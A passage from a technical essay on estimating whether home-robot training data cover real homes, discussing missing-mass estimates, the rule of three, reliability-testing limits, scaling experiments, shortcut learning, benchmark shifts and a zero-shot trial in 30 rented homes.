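$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\Phi_1}{n}\right] = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[M_0] = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n} .$$

The two sums differ only in the exponent, and the gap between them is never more than $1/n$.

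If the maker has 10,000 sightings and 600 types that appear once, an estimated 6% of new sightings will be of types absent from the data. A tidying run with 50 sightings would then include three such objects on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case expected squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, where n is the number of sightings. The typical error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points with 10,000 sightings, but it can reach 7.9 points with 100.

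Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, illustrate the trouble with small samples using 15 answers from a language model to one question. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimate of missing mass is 3/15, or 20%. One more or one fewer meaning that occurs once would change the estimate by nearly seven percentage points. Their correction moves the estimate towards 50%, and moves it further when types seen only once make up more of the data. Here it raises the estimate only to 20.4%, and on artificial distributions the corrected estimates were about as good as the originals.

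The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort objects. If every chipped or patterned mug is a separate type, nearly every type is seen only once and the estimated missing mass approaches 100%. If the only types are containers, tools and food, the estimate is close to zero. A sensible type groups objects that the robot can handle in the same way, but the engineers may not know in advance which objects those are.

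### A random sample of the right homes

The Good-Turing estimate requires no assumption about how common the various types are, but it does require the sightings to be independent draws from the same distribution as the next one. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) applies missing mass to training data on the explicit assumption that those data are a random sample. For a home robot, that assumption is in doubt. An estimate from BitRobot's recordings would apply only to further homes chosen in the same way, not to Norwegian ones.

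Sightings from the same home are not independent either. Suppose the 10,000 sightings come from 50 homes, 200 from each. Besides the 600 types seen only once, another 400 types appear three times each, with all three sightings in the same home. The standard formula ignores these 400 because it counts only types seen once. The engineers should instead take out one home at a time and count its sightings of types that appear in no other home. The total across all homes is 600 + 3 × 400 = 1,800, so an estimated 18% of sightings in a new home will be of unseen types, compared with 6% under the standard formula.

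### Heavy tails

Collecting more data reduces the missing mass, but how quickly depends on how the rare types are distributed. Imagine two populations of household objects. In the first, 3,600 types are equally common. In the second, the frequency of the $j$-th most common type is proportional to $1/j^{1.43}$, so a few types are very common and there are infinitely many rare ones. After 10,000 sightings, both populations would give about 620 types seen exactly once, and so an estimated missing mass of about 6%.

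| Sightings | Unseen share, equally common types | Unseen share, many rare types | Types seen, many rare types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 890 |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 3.1% | 4,400 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 1.6% | 22,000 |
| 10,000,000 | practically zero | 0.8% | 112,000 |

The second population has a heavy tail. Each unseen type is extremely rare, but there are so many that together they remain common. If frequencies are proportional to $j^{-1/\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the missing mass shrinks roughly as $n^{-(1-\alpha)}$. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.7, so ten times as much data only halves the missing mass.

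The number of types seen exactly twice, $\Phi_2$, shows which population the maker is dealing with. It would be about 860 in the first and 90 in the second. The Good-Toulmin formula uses such counts to predict how many new types will turn up in a further $tn$ sightings:

$$\widehat{U} = t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \dots$$

Vipulanandan and colleagues note that it performs well up to $t = 1$ and can become unstable beyond that. A maker can therefore predict what doubling its data would add, but not what ten times as much would add.

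The distribution of household objects probably has a heavy tail, since many objects in BEHAVIOR-1K are rarely used. This evidence is limited because BEHAVIOR-1K is built around a list of activities and does not record what homes contain.

The formula gives zero whenever no type appears exactly once, but the true missing mass may still be slightly above zero, so an estimate of zero does not prove that the data are complete. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that the estimate becomes accurate in relative terms for a class of heavy-tailed distributions, but may not for others. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can achieve this relative accuracy for every distribution.

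### What a clean record proves

A maker also needs to know how often the robot fails, including when it has never failed in testing. If the robot fails with probability $p$ on each task, it completes $n$ independent tasks without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

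because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that the robot fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, the maker needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the robot fails once, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n for n trials, and the maker needs some 47,000 trials. At the 130.5 seconds per task that Pyo and colleagues measured for a human operator, 30,000 tasks would take one robot 45 days of continuous work. That is manageable, but making the trials independent samples of real use is harder, since 30,000 runs in one laboratory kitchen bound the failure rate only for that kitchen.

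The same formula works for homes. If none of 30 randomly chosen homes has a certain condition, such as a stairlift, the condition may still occur in up to $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$ = 9.5% of homes. Among 100,000 customers, that is 9,500 households. To lower the bound to 1%, the maker would have to visit 299 homes and find the condition in none of them.

The two estimates are consistent. By the rule of three, a particular type that is absent from 10,000 independent sightings probably accounts for less than 0.03% of all sightings, but the unseen types together may account for 6%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) distinguishes the total probability of unseen events from the probability of any one of them.

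### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers reached the practical limits of such testing long before robots learned from data. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. That is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

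Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli examined an experiment in which programmers removed faults from a program one by one. The program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

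Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They treat probability as a degree of belief, which the tester updates with each result. Suppose a tester starts with no preference among possible failure rates, then watches a robot work for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it will work for another $t$ hours without failing is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the tester can be 99% confident that the robot will work for the next ten hours without failing, but only 50% confident that it will do so for the next 1,000. Evidence that the developers' methods worked well on earlier products raises this confidence, but not dramatically.

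Home robots may not need to be as reliable as an airliner. If a maker wants to show that its robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours, it needs three million hours without one. A thousand robots working day and night would take 125 days to accumulate those hours. A large company could afford that, but it would expose households to an unproven robot unless it found another realistic place to run the trials.

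Faster computers now let engineers simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but say the main doubt is then whether the test set-up is trustworthy. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can feasibly collect.

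### Weighting failures by expected use

Reliability engineers call the expected frequencies of use an operational profile. The profile estimates the deployment distribution and supplies the weights in the first section's formula for overall success. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the profile to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong.

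Dong and colleagues first divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They then estimate each cell's share of real use from the density of the data around it, and sample inputs within the cell to measure how often the classifier errs. The overall error rate is the average of the cells' error rates, weighted by their shares of use. Their demonstration with two-dimensional data uses 62,500 cells. Photographs would need far too many cells, so for those they estimate the shares from compressed image features.

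The calculation assumes that the data follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues admit that this may not hold, because developers usually collect balanced training data.

Another weakness is that, in cells with no data, the method takes the classifier's own majority answer as the correct label. A classifier that calls every input in such a cell a mug therefore gets an error rate of zero for that cell, even if every input there actually shows a candle. This makes the method weakest on the unseen remainder, where a home robot's maker most needs an independent answer.

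### When engineers have enough driving scenarios

Researchers on automated driving have tried to define when they can stop collecting data. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) compare the task to working out how many football stickers one must buy to complete a set. They sort recorded driving into scenario types, such as lane changes and emergency braking, and calculate how common each is. They then add a hypothetical type that nobody has seen and choose a probability for it. Next, they simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times. Engineers may stop collecting data if they have recorded more scenarios than the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repetitions, and no new type has appeared.

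In most of their examples, a hidden type with a probability of 1 in 1,000 required about 3,000 scenarios and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 required about 30,000, which matches the rule of three. If some known types are very rare, they determine how many scenarios are required. One set of city scenarios needed 46,000 draws even though the hidden type had a probability of 1 in 1,000.

The method limits the chance of missing any one hidden type, but it can still miss some when there are many rare types (a heavy tail). If there are 100 hidden types, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, then each has a 95% chance of appearing in 30,000 scenarios, and on average five will not appear. The chance of seeing all 100 is 0.6%.

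The result also depends on the categories. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to three-second scenes from drone recordings of German motorways, which a neural network had sorted into categories. For a hidden category of 1 in 1,000, they needed 3,853 scenes with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. Their training set of 9,841 scenes was therefore complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128 or 253. They warn that using too few categories may group unlike scenes together. They also selected the scenes so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, unlike on real motorways, so the probabilities in the calculation don't describe ordinary traffic.

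de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, instead ask whether the data show enough of the variation within one activity, such as braking. They estimate the distribution of its characteristics and treat the data as more complete when the expected error of that estimate is smaller. Since the measure squares and adds up errors in density, a very rare kind of braking has little influence on it. The method also assumes that every scenario fits into a finite set of classes, and its authors left the completeness of those classes to later work.

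Driving researchers have advantages that makers of home robots lack. Roßberg and colleagues could describe a scene by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, but no such short description exists for a kitchen. Traffic rules restrict what drivers do, and researchers can record thousands of different drivers with a camera above a motorway, without needing access to anyone's home. A domestic robot mostly records the same family, so its scenarios are not independent samples from the population of homes. Even on roads, a single scenario database usually covers only one region or country. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes SUNRISE, a European project that links such databases so users can search several at once for scenarios that fit a given ODD.

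### Updates and changing homes

The rule of three assumes that a robot's failure rate stays the same. A software update in effect creates a different robot, so the old version's failure-free record no longer applies. Suppose a maker has 500 test robots that each do two tasks a day, for a total of 30,000 tasks in 30 days. If the maker updates the software every month, even a version with no failures can't support a claim of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 tasks.

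Replaying old tests restores only part of the evidence. In an example from Hauer and colleagues, a car in a recorded test moves into a gap between two others and gets too close to one. A new version of the software keeps a larger distance, so the car does not change lanes and the test no longer checks lane changes. An update can also introduce faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that repairs to some large systems eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They recommend small changes whose effects on the rest of the system are simple and well understood, which is hard to arrange when the update is a retrained policy.

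Homes also change. An update leaves the list of objects in customers' homes mostly unchanged, but a new baby, a puppy or a move to a smaller flat brings in types of object that were rare or absent before. The Good-Turing estimate describes the period when the maker collected the sample, so the maker has to keep sampling to find out whether it still holds.

### Fewer hazards than objects

A robot does not have to tell a garlic press from a nutcracker to avoid hurting anyone, so a maker could argue that its data need to cover only kinds of hazard, such as hot, sharp, heavy, breakable or poisonous things. If the maker relabels the 10,000 sightings this way and every class appears many times, the Good-Turing estimate drops from 6% to zero. By the rule of three, any single class missing from the data probably accounts for less than 0.03% of sightings.

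This works only if the robot puts unfamiliar objects in the right class. The maker can test this by training the robot without the 600 one-off types and then checking how it classifies them. Leaving them out makes them new to the robot, so they are a natural sample of the types it has yet to encounter. If it classifies all 600 correctly, its error rate on unseen types is probably below 0.5%. Unseen types make up about 6% of sightings, so misclassified new objects would probably account for less than about 0.03% of the total. These estimates assume that the sample came from homes like those where the robot will work.

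Some hazards do not belong to a single object, as with the blueberries and the looped lamp cord. Sorting objects into classes misses these hazards, and a list of dangerous relations between objects could also have a heavy tail.

The other way to limit harm is a simple protective layer, separate from the learned policy, that stops the robot or restricts its force. Littlewood and Strigini recommend isolating safety functions in simple subsystems, because such subsystems are easier to evaluate. They also mention British nuclear guidelines under which designers could not assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers therefore also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms.

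Suppose the policy does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and the layer misses 1 danger in 100. If the two fail independently, harm occurs in 1 task in 100,000. The maker could support the first figure with about 3,000 tasks without a dangerous action and the second with 300 tests of the layer without a miss, whereas testing the whole robot directly would take 300,000 tasks.

It is doubtful, though, that the policy and the layer fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program, each run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence predicts. If a dim lamp hides a child from both the policy and the layer, the layer might miss one danger in five, and harm would occur in 1 task in 5,000. To rule this out, the maker would have to test the layer on 300 dangers that the policy causes. These arise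 once in 1,000 tasks, so collecting them would take 300,000 tasks, the same number the layer was meant to save. Staged dangers are much easier to collect, but the maker must then show that they resemble the real ones.

The timing of errors matters too. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, notes that checks on a model's output may filter out isolated errors, but consecutive errors are harder to detect. A layer that compares successive images can correct a single frame in which the child goes undetected, but it probably can't correct two seconds of such frames.

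A protective layer is most convincing when it does not need to recognize anything. A motor too weak to crush a finger stays too weak in any lighting, in any country and after a software update, so the maker can establish that limit without sampling homes. A weak motor does not address the hazards involving the blueberry, the bleach or the pitcher, because those harms do not depend on the robot's strength. For those hazards, the maker still needs evidence that the policy behaves well in unseen homes.

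## Controlled experiments on which differences between places matter

No customer's kitchen is identical to a training kitchen, but many of the differences don't affect how well a robot works. Researchers run experiments to find the ones that do. Some experiments vary the training data and keep the test the same, while others keep the same trained policy and vary the test. In both kinds, researchers try to change one thing at a time so that if the robot does worse, they know what caused it.

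### More places or more demonstrations

A company with a fixed budget can record many demonstrations in a few homes or a few in many homes. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two institutes in Shanghai compared these choices in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They concentrated on two tasks. In one, a robot arm picks up a drink bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a red coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forward on a mouse pad. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that was easy to carry between places.

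For the main experiment, they recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environment-object pairs, then ran each policy in eight new environments with new objects, five times in each. Testers ran the policies in shuffled order from identical starting positions and gave each step of the task up to three points. The whole study took more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. The table gives the average scores, scaled so that 1 is perfect.

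| Training pairs | Bottle and mug | Computer mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The policies trained on more pairs also had more demonstrations, but scores still rose with the number of pairs among policies with roughly equal totals. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 environments and 64 objects, the score for the computer mouse rose from 0.29 with 64 demonstrations to 0.66 with 800, and was 0.63 with 6,400. The researchers recommend about 50 demonstrations per pair for tasks of this difficulty. For a maker of home robots, this suggests that the number of homes in a data set matters more than the hours of data.

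The robot handled new objects better than new places. In a separate experiment in a single environment, training on eight objects was enough for it to score at least 0.8 on unseen objects. Training with a single object in eight environments gave scores of only 0.69 for the bottle and 0.60 for the mouse in unseen environments.

### Predicting how much data a robot needs

The researchers found that the gap between a policy's score $S$ and a perfect score shrinks roughly as a power of the number of training pairs $N$. They found no clear power law for the number of demonstrations when the environments and objects stayed fixed. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six computer-mouse results gives

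$$1 - S \approx 1.26\,N^{-0.68} .$$

Each doubling of the number of pairs therefore cuts the gap by about 38%. Setting the gap to 0.01 and solving for $N$ with unrounded coefficients gives a prediction of 1,191 pairs for a score of 0.99. The researchers made the same prediction but left testing it to future work.

The prediction is unreliable because it extends the curve to 37 times the largest number of pairs in the experiment, and six points are too few to determine the curve's shape. The formula gives a gap of 1.26 for a single pair, although a gap can't exceed 1. The real scores improve slowly at first and faster later, so a line through only the last three points predicts about 175 pairs instead of 1,191. For the bottle, the six-point method predicts about 3,200 pairs.

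Fitting a power law also means assuming that enough data will remove every error. The researchers recognize that some error may remain however much data they collect, but they considered six points too few to estimate it. If the remaining error were 0.02, no number of pairs would bring the score to 0.99. The curve also describes only one kind of policy. When the researchers replaced the policy's pretrained image network with one trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, the score for the bottle fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

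Most importantly for a robot maker, the curve describes places like those in the study. The hand-held gripper tracks its own position by camera, which can fail in dark areas or in front of blank walls, so the researchers advise choosing places with plenty of visual detail. They also advise keeping other moving things out of the picture. These are sensible rules for recording, but they exclude dim light, children and pets, which all make kitchens difficult.

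Policies for two further tasks, trained on 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations of each, succeeded in 87.5% of trials at folding towels and 90% at unplugging chargers. The researchers conclude that such a policy can work in any new environment, but eight test environments are weak evidence for that. The robot never failed completely in any of the eight. Even if they were a random sample, though, it could still fail completely in up to 31% of places, by the same calculation as for the stairlift.

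### A comparison model trained on the test homes

The gap to a perfect score combines two kinds of failure. Some failures happen because the new place differs from the training places, and others would happen anywhere, perhaps because the gripper is clumsy. To separate them, researchers can train a second policy on data from the test places themselves. If $S_N$ is the score of a policy trained in $N$ other homes and $S^*$ is the score of this comparison policy, then

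$$1 - S_N = (1 - S^*) + (S^* - S_N) .$$

In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence estimated how much worse a robot policy performs when its training data doesn't match the places where it works. The policy, also called π0.5, controls two-armed robots on wheels. The company had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes. It trained versions of the policy on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each version the same number of distinct training samples so that only the variety of places differed.

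Each version controlled robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed, with partial credit for completed steps. Average performance generally improved with the number of training locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as the comparison policy, which had data from the test homes.

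For these chores, the mismatch between training and test homes noticeably hurt performance when the training data came from a few homes, but had little effect when it came from about a hundred. Most of the failures that remained with 104 training locations would probably have happened even with training data from the test homes, so recording another hundred homes would prevent few of them. The maker would do better to improve the robot's grasping or planning.

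However, performing "about as well" does not prove equivalence. In the paper's comparisons of training mixtures, each model had ten trials on each of the four chores. If two models each succeeded in 32 of 40 pass-or-fail trials, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them would run from about −15 to +15 percentage points. An average over four chores can also hide a mismatch that affects only one. In another test, where robots had to pick out objects named in an instruction, performance improved with more training locations, but more slowly for kinds of object absent from the training data than for familiar kinds.

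The figure of 104 also understates how much data the policy was trained on. Every version was first trained on data from other robots, including stationary arms in many other homes. When the researchers left out this first stage, even the policy trained on data from the test homes did significantly worse. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a web announcement of the same policy, reports success rates with one source left out at a time. On unfamiliar kinds of object, the full policy succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 74% without pictures and text from the web, 49% without laboratory data from other robots, and 31% without data from the stationary arms in other homes. A maker can't conclude that 100 homes are enough for a robot trained without these other sources.

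### What π0.7 adds

A year later, Ai, Amin and colleagues at the company (*π0.7*, 2026) tested a newer policy on 14 sequences of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The policy followed instructions significantly better than π0.5. But the researchers acknowledge that the training data is so broad that it is difficult to quantify how novel the test instructions are. The instructions may have resembled ones in the data.

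They also tested whether the variety of the data matters apart from its quantity. They trained one version of the policy without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on short tasks absent from the training data, such as scooping rice into a cooker. This experiment varied the tasks, so it is not direct evidence about the variety of homes.

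More data could even make performance worse. In a laundry-folding experiment, Ai and colleagues ranked demonstrations by speed and quality and trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them. Models trained without speed and quality labels sometimes got worse as weaker demonstrations were added, while models trained with the labels kept improving. Two makers with recordings from the same homes could therefore get different results.

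### When the data teach a shortcut

Variety between homes can also mislead a policy if the differences correlate with the tasks. Suppose a company films a robot putting away mugs in one kitchen and plates in another. The policy can learn to tell the tasks apart by the wallpaper and ignore the instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this shortcut learning, which means relying on features of the scene that are unrelated to the task.

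They found the conditions for it in Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory's images were far less varied than those in ordinary image collections, and images from different laboratories overlapped little. Three policies trained on the collection were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one laboratory's data. All three reached for a cola can, as in another laboratory's data.

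Xing and colleagues explain the effect with information theory. Let $u$ be a feature that matters, such as the object to pick up, and $v$ one that doesn't, such as the camera's viewpoint. In data from two laboratories of equal size that share no objects or viewpoints, the viewpoint reveals which laboratory a recording came from, and so reveals one bit of information about the object. As a share of the average uncertainty in $u$ and $v$, this is

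$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of objects and viewpoints within each laboratory. With one object and one viewpoint per laboratory, $C$ is 0 and the share is 1, so the viewpoint gives away the object completely. With four equally common objects and four viewpoints in each, $C$ is 8 and the share drops to a third. The viewpoint still gives away the laboratory, but four objects remain possible, so the policy has to use the instruction as well.

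The formula assumes that objects and viewpoints vary independently within each laboratory. Xing and colleagues broke that assumption in simulation by giving each task its own viewpoint, while raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. This result qualifies the Tsinghua study's advice to use many environments with one object in each, because the policies in that study each did a single task, so the background could not reveal which task to do. A maker who filmed each chore in a different home would add homes but also create a shortcut, since the background would reveal the chore.

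Xing and colleagues then tested two remedies on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, an earlier policy from Physical Intelligence, on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When the viewpoints were swapped, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the success rate to 75%. Adding computer-generated views of the original scenes instead raised it to 55%. Both remedies also added training examples, so some of the gain may have come from having more data.

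Adding the third object increased the data's coverage from two of four possible pairs of object and viewpoint to four of six, but the two pairs in the test were still missing. The policy improved anyway because the data no longer tied every object to a viewpoint. Measuring coverage shows which pairs are missing, but not whether the remaining ones form a misleading pattern.

### Changing one factor at a time

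Researchers change the test scene one factor at a time to find which differences a robot struggles with. An experiment on the number of homes can show that variety matters without identifying those differences. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), an early example, used this method on a real robot and a simulated one. Distracting objects and new lighting were relatively easy for the robots, while new table textures and camera positions were harder. New backgrounds were the easiest change for the real robot, but in simulation they were harder than distracting objects and new lighting.

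The real robot succeeded in 52.8% of trials when only the table texture was new, 55.6% when the background was also new, and 50.0% when distractors were added to the new table texture. The last two rates each differ from the first by one success in 36 trials, so adding a second change to the new table texture made no clear difference.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) later applied the same kind of test to many more policies and factors. It builds on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks that many policies now complete almost every time. It adds 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts, and 20 that occur while it is working. The study tested 17 policies on eight tasks. Without any shift, the policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of trials. Averaged over the static shifts, success fell to between 33.9% and 71.2%, and every policy lost at least 25 percentage points.

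These averages combine kinds of change that had very different effects. The table gives success rates for three policies on one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, except for the first row, which covers all four. MolmoAct2 had the highest average of all 17 policies under static shifts.

| Change to the scene | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all four groups) | 93.3% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
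| New table texture | 98.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Different lighting and scene colours | 95.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Objects in different colours | 96.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Extra clutter | 93.3% | 98.3% | 91.7% |
| Object to pick up moved | 73.3% | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| Destination moved | 51.7% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Height of destination or support changed | 15.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Approach or path restricted | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
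| Camera moved | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Changes that affected only appearance did little harm, but changes that required a different movement did a lot, including some that a person would hardly notice. If this holds for the kitchen robot, its maker should worry less about collecting every colour of worktop and more about counter heights and narrow gaps. Camera position, in the last row, is a property of the robot rather than the kitchen, so a knocked camera could severely impair the robot even in a kitchen that matches the training data perfectly.

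The table is not a general ranking of factors, because the results depend on how large each change is. The benchmark's developers chose how far to move the camera and how much to dim the light, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. A camera shift of a millimetre might have no effect, while near darkness might make every policy fail. Table texture was among the harder factors in the 2023 study and among the easiest here, which could reflect better policies or milder textures. To make such results relevant to homes, a robot maker would have to base the size of each change on measurements from homes, such as how much counter heights vary.

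The benchmark also leaves out several factors that matter in a kitchen. It does not vary mass, friction or stiffness, so it has no equivalent of the full carton, and none of its 42 shifts adds a person or an animal. It runs entirely in simulation, so it cannot show whether simulated scores predict real ones.

Training on the troublesome changes can help, though a little data is evidently enough for only some of them. The developers gave π0.5 ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks, covering five kinds of change. Its average success on the test tasks under those kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. With an obstacle in the path it rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, but with a shifted camera it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

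### Changes in combination and during a task

Homes differ in several ways at once. The Tsinghua researchers varied whole environments partly for this reason, arguing that real-world performance depends on interactions among many factors. Some results from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* support them. The five policies tested succeeded 69.6% to 87.5% of the time when the object fitted its container more tightly, and 86.7% to 99.2% of the time when the object's colour changed. With both changes, they succeeded 9.2% to 12.9% of the time.

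If the two changes caused failures independently, Cosmos Policy, which did best on each change alone, would have succeeded in about 87% of trials with both, but it succeeded in only 12.9%. However, all five success rates with both changes are close to one in eight, and the benchmark has eight test tasks. The policies may have managed one task and failed at the other seven, in which case the cause could be how those particular scenes combine the changes. Other combinations caused far fewer failures. With a resized object on a new table texture, the same policies succeeded in 73.8% to 82.5% of trials.

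The timing of a change also matters. Changes during a task lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points across all 17 policies. A policy's success with a change made before the task was a poor predictor of its success with a similar change during the task. The policy LingBot-VA, for example, succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the destination had moved before the start and 29.2% when it moved partway through. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of trials when the change came before the start and 60.8% when it came during the task. Tests in kitchens where nothing moves therefore cannot replace tests where things move while the robot is working, such as when a child slides the bowl away as the robot reaches for it.

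### Data matched for success but not for safety

The experiments described above counted completed tasks. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also measured harm, using simulated scenes in matched sets of three. Each set used the same objects and instruction throughout. In the first scene, the obvious action was safe. In the second, a different arrangement made that action dangerous, for example because the object to be removed was holding up something heavy. The third scene had an equally unusual arrangement without the danger.

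Seven models completed the task without harm in 85.9% of the safe scenes on average, and triggered the hazard in 83.6% of the dangerous ones. They triggered a hazard in at most 1.4% of the third kind of scene, so the unusual appearance was not the cause. The models always identified the right object, and they usually acted exactly as they had in the safe scene. People shown a sample of 30 scenes could usually tell which were dangerous. Trials with physical robots showed a similar pattern.

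Data that match a home well enough for a robot to complete its tasks may therefore not match it well enough for the robot to work safely. The looped lamp cord is the same kind of danger, because it depends on how familiar objects are connected. Ordinary tests would rarely reveal it. If one run in 1,000 began with such an arrangement, a robot that triggered the hazard 83.6% of the time would cause harm in about one run in 1,200, and its overall success rate would barely change.

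Liu and colleagues also trained a separate model on their scenes to predict the consequences of a robot's actions and block dangerous actions. In simulation, it cut the rate of triggered hazards by an average of 76.3 percentage points across five policies, and it worked nearly as well on types of scene left out of its training. The model relies on recognition, unlike simpler protective layers, so its maker would have to show that its own training data match customers' homes.

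### From causes to frequencies

When researchers change only the height of a shelf and the success rate collapses over many trials, they can be confident that the change in height caused the collapse. This conclusion applies only to that policy and to a change of that size, and it does not explain why the policy failed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that policies reached for the place where an object had been during training, even after the object had been moved or removed, but cautions that this does not prove memorization.

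In the formula for overall success, $A = \sum_i w_i a_i$, controlled experiments can estimate the success rates $a_i$ but not the shares $w_i$, because the experimenter decides how many test scenes contain each condition. Liu and colleagues built their dangerous scenes on purpose, so the 83.6% figure is not an accident rate for real homes.

A maker can still use the experiments to decide which shares to measure. For π0.5, success was similar with new textures, new colours and extra clutter, so even large errors in a survey's figures for how common these are would have little effect on the estimated success rate. But mistaking ten runs in every hundred with a restricted path for runs with a new texture would change the estimate by about nine percentage points. A survey for a robot with this policy should therefore focus on gaps, counter heights and how often people leave things in the way.

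## Trials in homes the robot had never seen

A maker can skip the survey by testing the robot in homes that supplied no training data and counting how often it succeeds. Gaps, lamps and counter heights vary across these homes, so the success rate already reflects how common each one is. These zero-shot trials are the most direct test of whether the training data prepared the robot for new homes, but the result applies only to homes like those the maker chose.

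### Figure's trial in 30 rented homes

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, announced one of the largest such trials on 17 September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and posted four hours of video of its robots working there. The robots tidied away toys, folded towels and made beds. Their policy, Helix 2.5, had first learned from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. Figure then fine-tuned a separate version for each chore with data from other places. Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that the robots had been trained on these chores but had never seen the homes or the objects in them.

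The Korean article *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) describes Figure's rules for the trial. Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding, after an AI model and then a person had checked that none of them appeared in the data for the three chores. The robot used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home. Figure used one fixed version of the policy per chore in all 30 homes, and did not use results from the trial to choose it. Before each run, people scattered 13 to 15 toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels in a heap or rumpled the bed.

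A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore within a time limit, such as one minute per toy or three minutes per towel. Folding a towel but missing the basket counted as a failure. If somebody had to step in for safety, the run ended and counted as a failure.

Figure ran a second policy under the same conditions, with the same design and the same data for each chore, but without pretraining on Index.

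| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
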